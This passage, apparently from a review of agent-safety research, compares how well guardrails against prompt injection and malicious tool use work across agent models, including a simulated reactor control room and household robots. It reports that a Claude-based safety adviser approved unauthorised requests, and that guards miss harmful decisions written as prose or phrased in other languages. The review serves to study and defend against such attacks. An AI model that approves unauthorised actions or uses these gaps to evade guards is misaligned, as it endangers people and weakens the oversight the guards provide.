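Kachuee and colleagues also tested Delimiter, a simpler defence that marks untrusted text in the agent's prompt and relies on the agent to treat it with caution. On ASB, which checks whether an agent runs a malicious tool, Delimiter cut attack success from 43.4% to 9.1% with Muse-Glimmer but only from 70.8% to 57.4% with Grok. Its effectiveness, like that of the safety instructions for office agents, depended heavily on the agent's model.

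How much a guardrail reduces an agent's usefulness can also vary with the model. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that removes risky tools from the agent's list and blocks dangerous calls. On 144 instructions, it raised the safety rate from 42% to 99% with GPT-4o and from 63% to 94% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure of useful work fell by 3 points with GPT-4o and 12 with Claude. It stayed at 7% with Llama 3.1 8B, but a score that low had little room to fall.

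### Opposite effects in a control room

In NRT-Bench, five agents running on the same language model operate the simulated plant. An attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function, such as the removal of heat from the reactor core. The simulator determines whether an attack succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The ten guardrail layers include checks on the source of a message and a rule that two agents must agree to important actions.

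Lee and colleagues tested the full stack from a normal start and during an accident, with and without an agent that acts as a safety adviser. The table shows attack success without and with the stack.

| Start | Adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | 18.1% → 1.4% (−16.7) | 33.3% → 43.1% (+9.8) |
| Normal | Off | 26.4% → 20.8% (−5.6) | 38.2% → 33.3% (−4.9) |
| Accident | On | 40.3% → 29.2% (−11.1) | 33.3% → 33.3% (0.0) |
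| Accident | Off | 23.6% → 29.2% (+5.6) | 40.8% → 44.4% (+3.6) |

According to the paper's text, the 11.1-point fall occurred in the accident setting without the adviser, but the results table shows a 5.6-point rise there. Averaged over all four rows of the table, the stack lowered attack success by 6.9 points with GPT and raised it by 2.1 points with Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails respond to structured requests for action, while Claude more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose that the checks missed.

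Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions. If the sessions are independent, these are the approximate 95% intervals for the three largest changes.

| Change | Interval |
|---|---|
| GPT, −16.7 | −26 to −7 |
| GPT, −11.1 | −27 to +4 |
| Claude, +9.8 | −6 to +26 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the guardrails made Claude less safe. The evidence that they affected the two models differently is stronger. In the normal setting with the adviser on, the two effects differ by about 26 points, with an interval of 8 to 45. But the 72 sessions are 36 attack strategies tried twice each, so they provide less information than 72 independent attacks would. If both tries of each strategy always had the same outcome, the interval would almost reach zero. The 26-point difference is also the largest of four such differences, and their average of 9 points has an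 interval that includes zero.

The attacks differed as well. Lee and colleagues call the workload identical in one place, but explain elsewhere that the attacking model wrote new messages for each agent model. Some of the difference between the agent models' results may therefore come from the quality of the attacks. When they replayed 149 fixed sessions, 13 succeeded against Claude and 17 against GPT, although Claude had been the more vulnerable model in the main test (37.5% versus 23.7%).

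The replay also included two open models. With Gemma 4, attacks succeeded in 11 of 76 sessions without the guardrails and 7 of 73 with them. With Qwen3.5, they succeeded in 7 of 76 sessions without the guardrails and 10 of 73 with them. The differences again go in opposite directions, but each is only a few sessions, and the sessions with and without guardrails contained different attacks.

### The same ranking with weaker protection

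Wang, Wang and colleagues ranked their twelve configurations by the average of five scores: how many unsafe instructions the guardrail caught, how often it prevented harm, how rarely it blocked safe instructions, how many safe tasks the robot completed, and how fast it worked. The ranking was the same with GPT-4o as with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The protection varied with the language model driving the agent. The next table shows how often unsafe instructions led to harm in the simulator, and what share of that harm each guardrail prevented compared with having no guardrail. It includes only the versions of Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard that read the text of the instruction.

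| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Prevented, GPT-4o | Prevented, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 58% | 58% |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 59% | 58% |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 50% | 43% |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 72% | 41% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 88% | 64% |

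With the RoboSafe guardrail, a robot did harm more than two and a half times as often when driven by DeepSeek as when driven by GPT-4o, even though DeepSeek was the safer model without a guardrail. The difference of 9.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 300 instructions was used under five kinds of attack, but even if each counts only once, the interval for the difference is about 4 to 14 points.

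A ranking doesn't show such changes because it gives only the order of the guardrails. If every guardrail let through twice as much harm, the order would stay the same. An engineer who could accept harm from at most 10% of unsafe instructions would approve RoboSafe with GPT-4o and reject it with DeepSeek.

Averaging five scores into an overall ranking hides even more of the change in protection between models. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but came last overall with both models, because it was slow and blocked 91% of safe instructions with GPT-4o and 75% with DeepSeek. Its overall rank therefore could not fall when its protection weakened. MADRA fell from second to eighth at preventing harm but kept its overall rank. Eight of the twelve configurations are also versions of two guard models, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, so the matching order across models is less impressive than it sounds.

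### Changing the model inside the guardrail

Many guardrails contain their own language model. Testing whether a guardrail works with another agent means replacing only the agent's model, because replacing the guardrail's model creates a different guardrail.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that compares prompts and responses with a growing collection of known attacks. When they changed the model inside the guardrail from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detection rate fell from 93.9% to 87.8%. They conclude that the design is not tied to a particular model. The guardrail did still work after the change, but it missed twice as many attacks (12.2%, up from 6.1%).

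They also varied the protected model, using three older chat models that did not call tools. The detection rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.0%. But the guardrail caught nearly all of these attacks by reading the prompt, before the protected model had written anything, so that model could hardly affect the result.

Some studies may have changed the guardrail's language model along with the agent's. In the household tests, MADRA has several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe before the robot starts planning. For one group of attacks with fixed wording, it missed 14% of unsafe instructions when the robot ran on GPT-4o and 28% when it ran on DeepSeek. Llama Guard, checking the same instructions at the same stage, missed 24% both times. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute MADRA's decline to attacks tailored to each robot model, but tailoring cannot explain a decline on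 fixed wording. The decline would make sense if the debating agents had switched models along with the robot.

In the control room, the safety adviser did change with the other agents, because it ran on the same model. Lee and colleagues found in their logs that the Claude adviser approved many unauthorised requests that the GPT adviser rejected. With the adviser off, the guardrail stack had nearly the same effect on both models: −5.6 and −4.9 points from a normal start, and +5.6 and +3.6 during an accident. With the adviser on, the effects differed by 26 and 11 points. The apparent interaction between guardrails and agent model may therefore largely reflect the change of adviser, though the samples are too small to be sure.

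Combining several agent models with several guard models would separate the two influences. None of these studies did so.

### What could reconcile the results

A guardrail's performance may depend on the format of the agent's output. The office agents worked in a framework that passes every tool call to the guardrail in a standard form, which may be why the guardrail helped all six. Guards can also react to text that has no effect on the action. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested 19 guards on identical tool calls while changing only the language of the user's request. Most of the open, small and purpose-built guards changed their verdicts more often than random variation would explain. Among the nine smallest guards, the rate of changes exceeded random variation by an average of 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. These changes occurred at steps where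 the agent's written reasoning repeated the request in English.

This makes the explanation by Lee and colleagues plausible, although the experiment varied the user's language and not the agent's model. The near-identical effects without the adviser count against the explanation, because the checks should have missed Claude's prose in those settings too. Counting the harmful decisions that never reached the checks would test the explanation directly.

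Baseline safety accounts for Grok's apparently smaller benefit in the tests by Kachuee and colleagues, but it cannot explain the control-room results, where Claude improved less than GPT despite having more room to improve. It also doesn't fit the office-agent results well, because Claude Opus 4.5 started with a higher score than Gemini or GPT and still gained about twice as much from the guardrail.

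Claude Opus 4.5 may have gained more because the guardrail ran on another Claude model, whose feedback it might follow more easily, but DeepSeek gained even more from the same guardrail. Sharing a model did not reliably help in the control room either, where attack success was higher with the adviser than without it in one of the four settings for both GPT and Claude. MAS-Guard used a guard model from one developer to protect agents running on models from three others, so the guard and agent models do not need to be closely related.

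Sampling noise could account for the apparent harm to Claude Haiku, but not for MAS-Guard's large reductions or RoboSafe's decline. Sampling noise may also explain why 50 of the 149 replayed control-room sessions defeated at least one of the four agent models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer from this result that each model has its own weaknesses. But if each model had failed at random at its own observed rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model, and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. Replaying the sessions several times with the same model would show whether it keeps failing on the same attacks.

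MAS-Guard's results are precise for the three agent models tested, but the prediction interval for a fourth would be wide, as it was for learners. Larger samples would not fix this, because so few agent models were tested.
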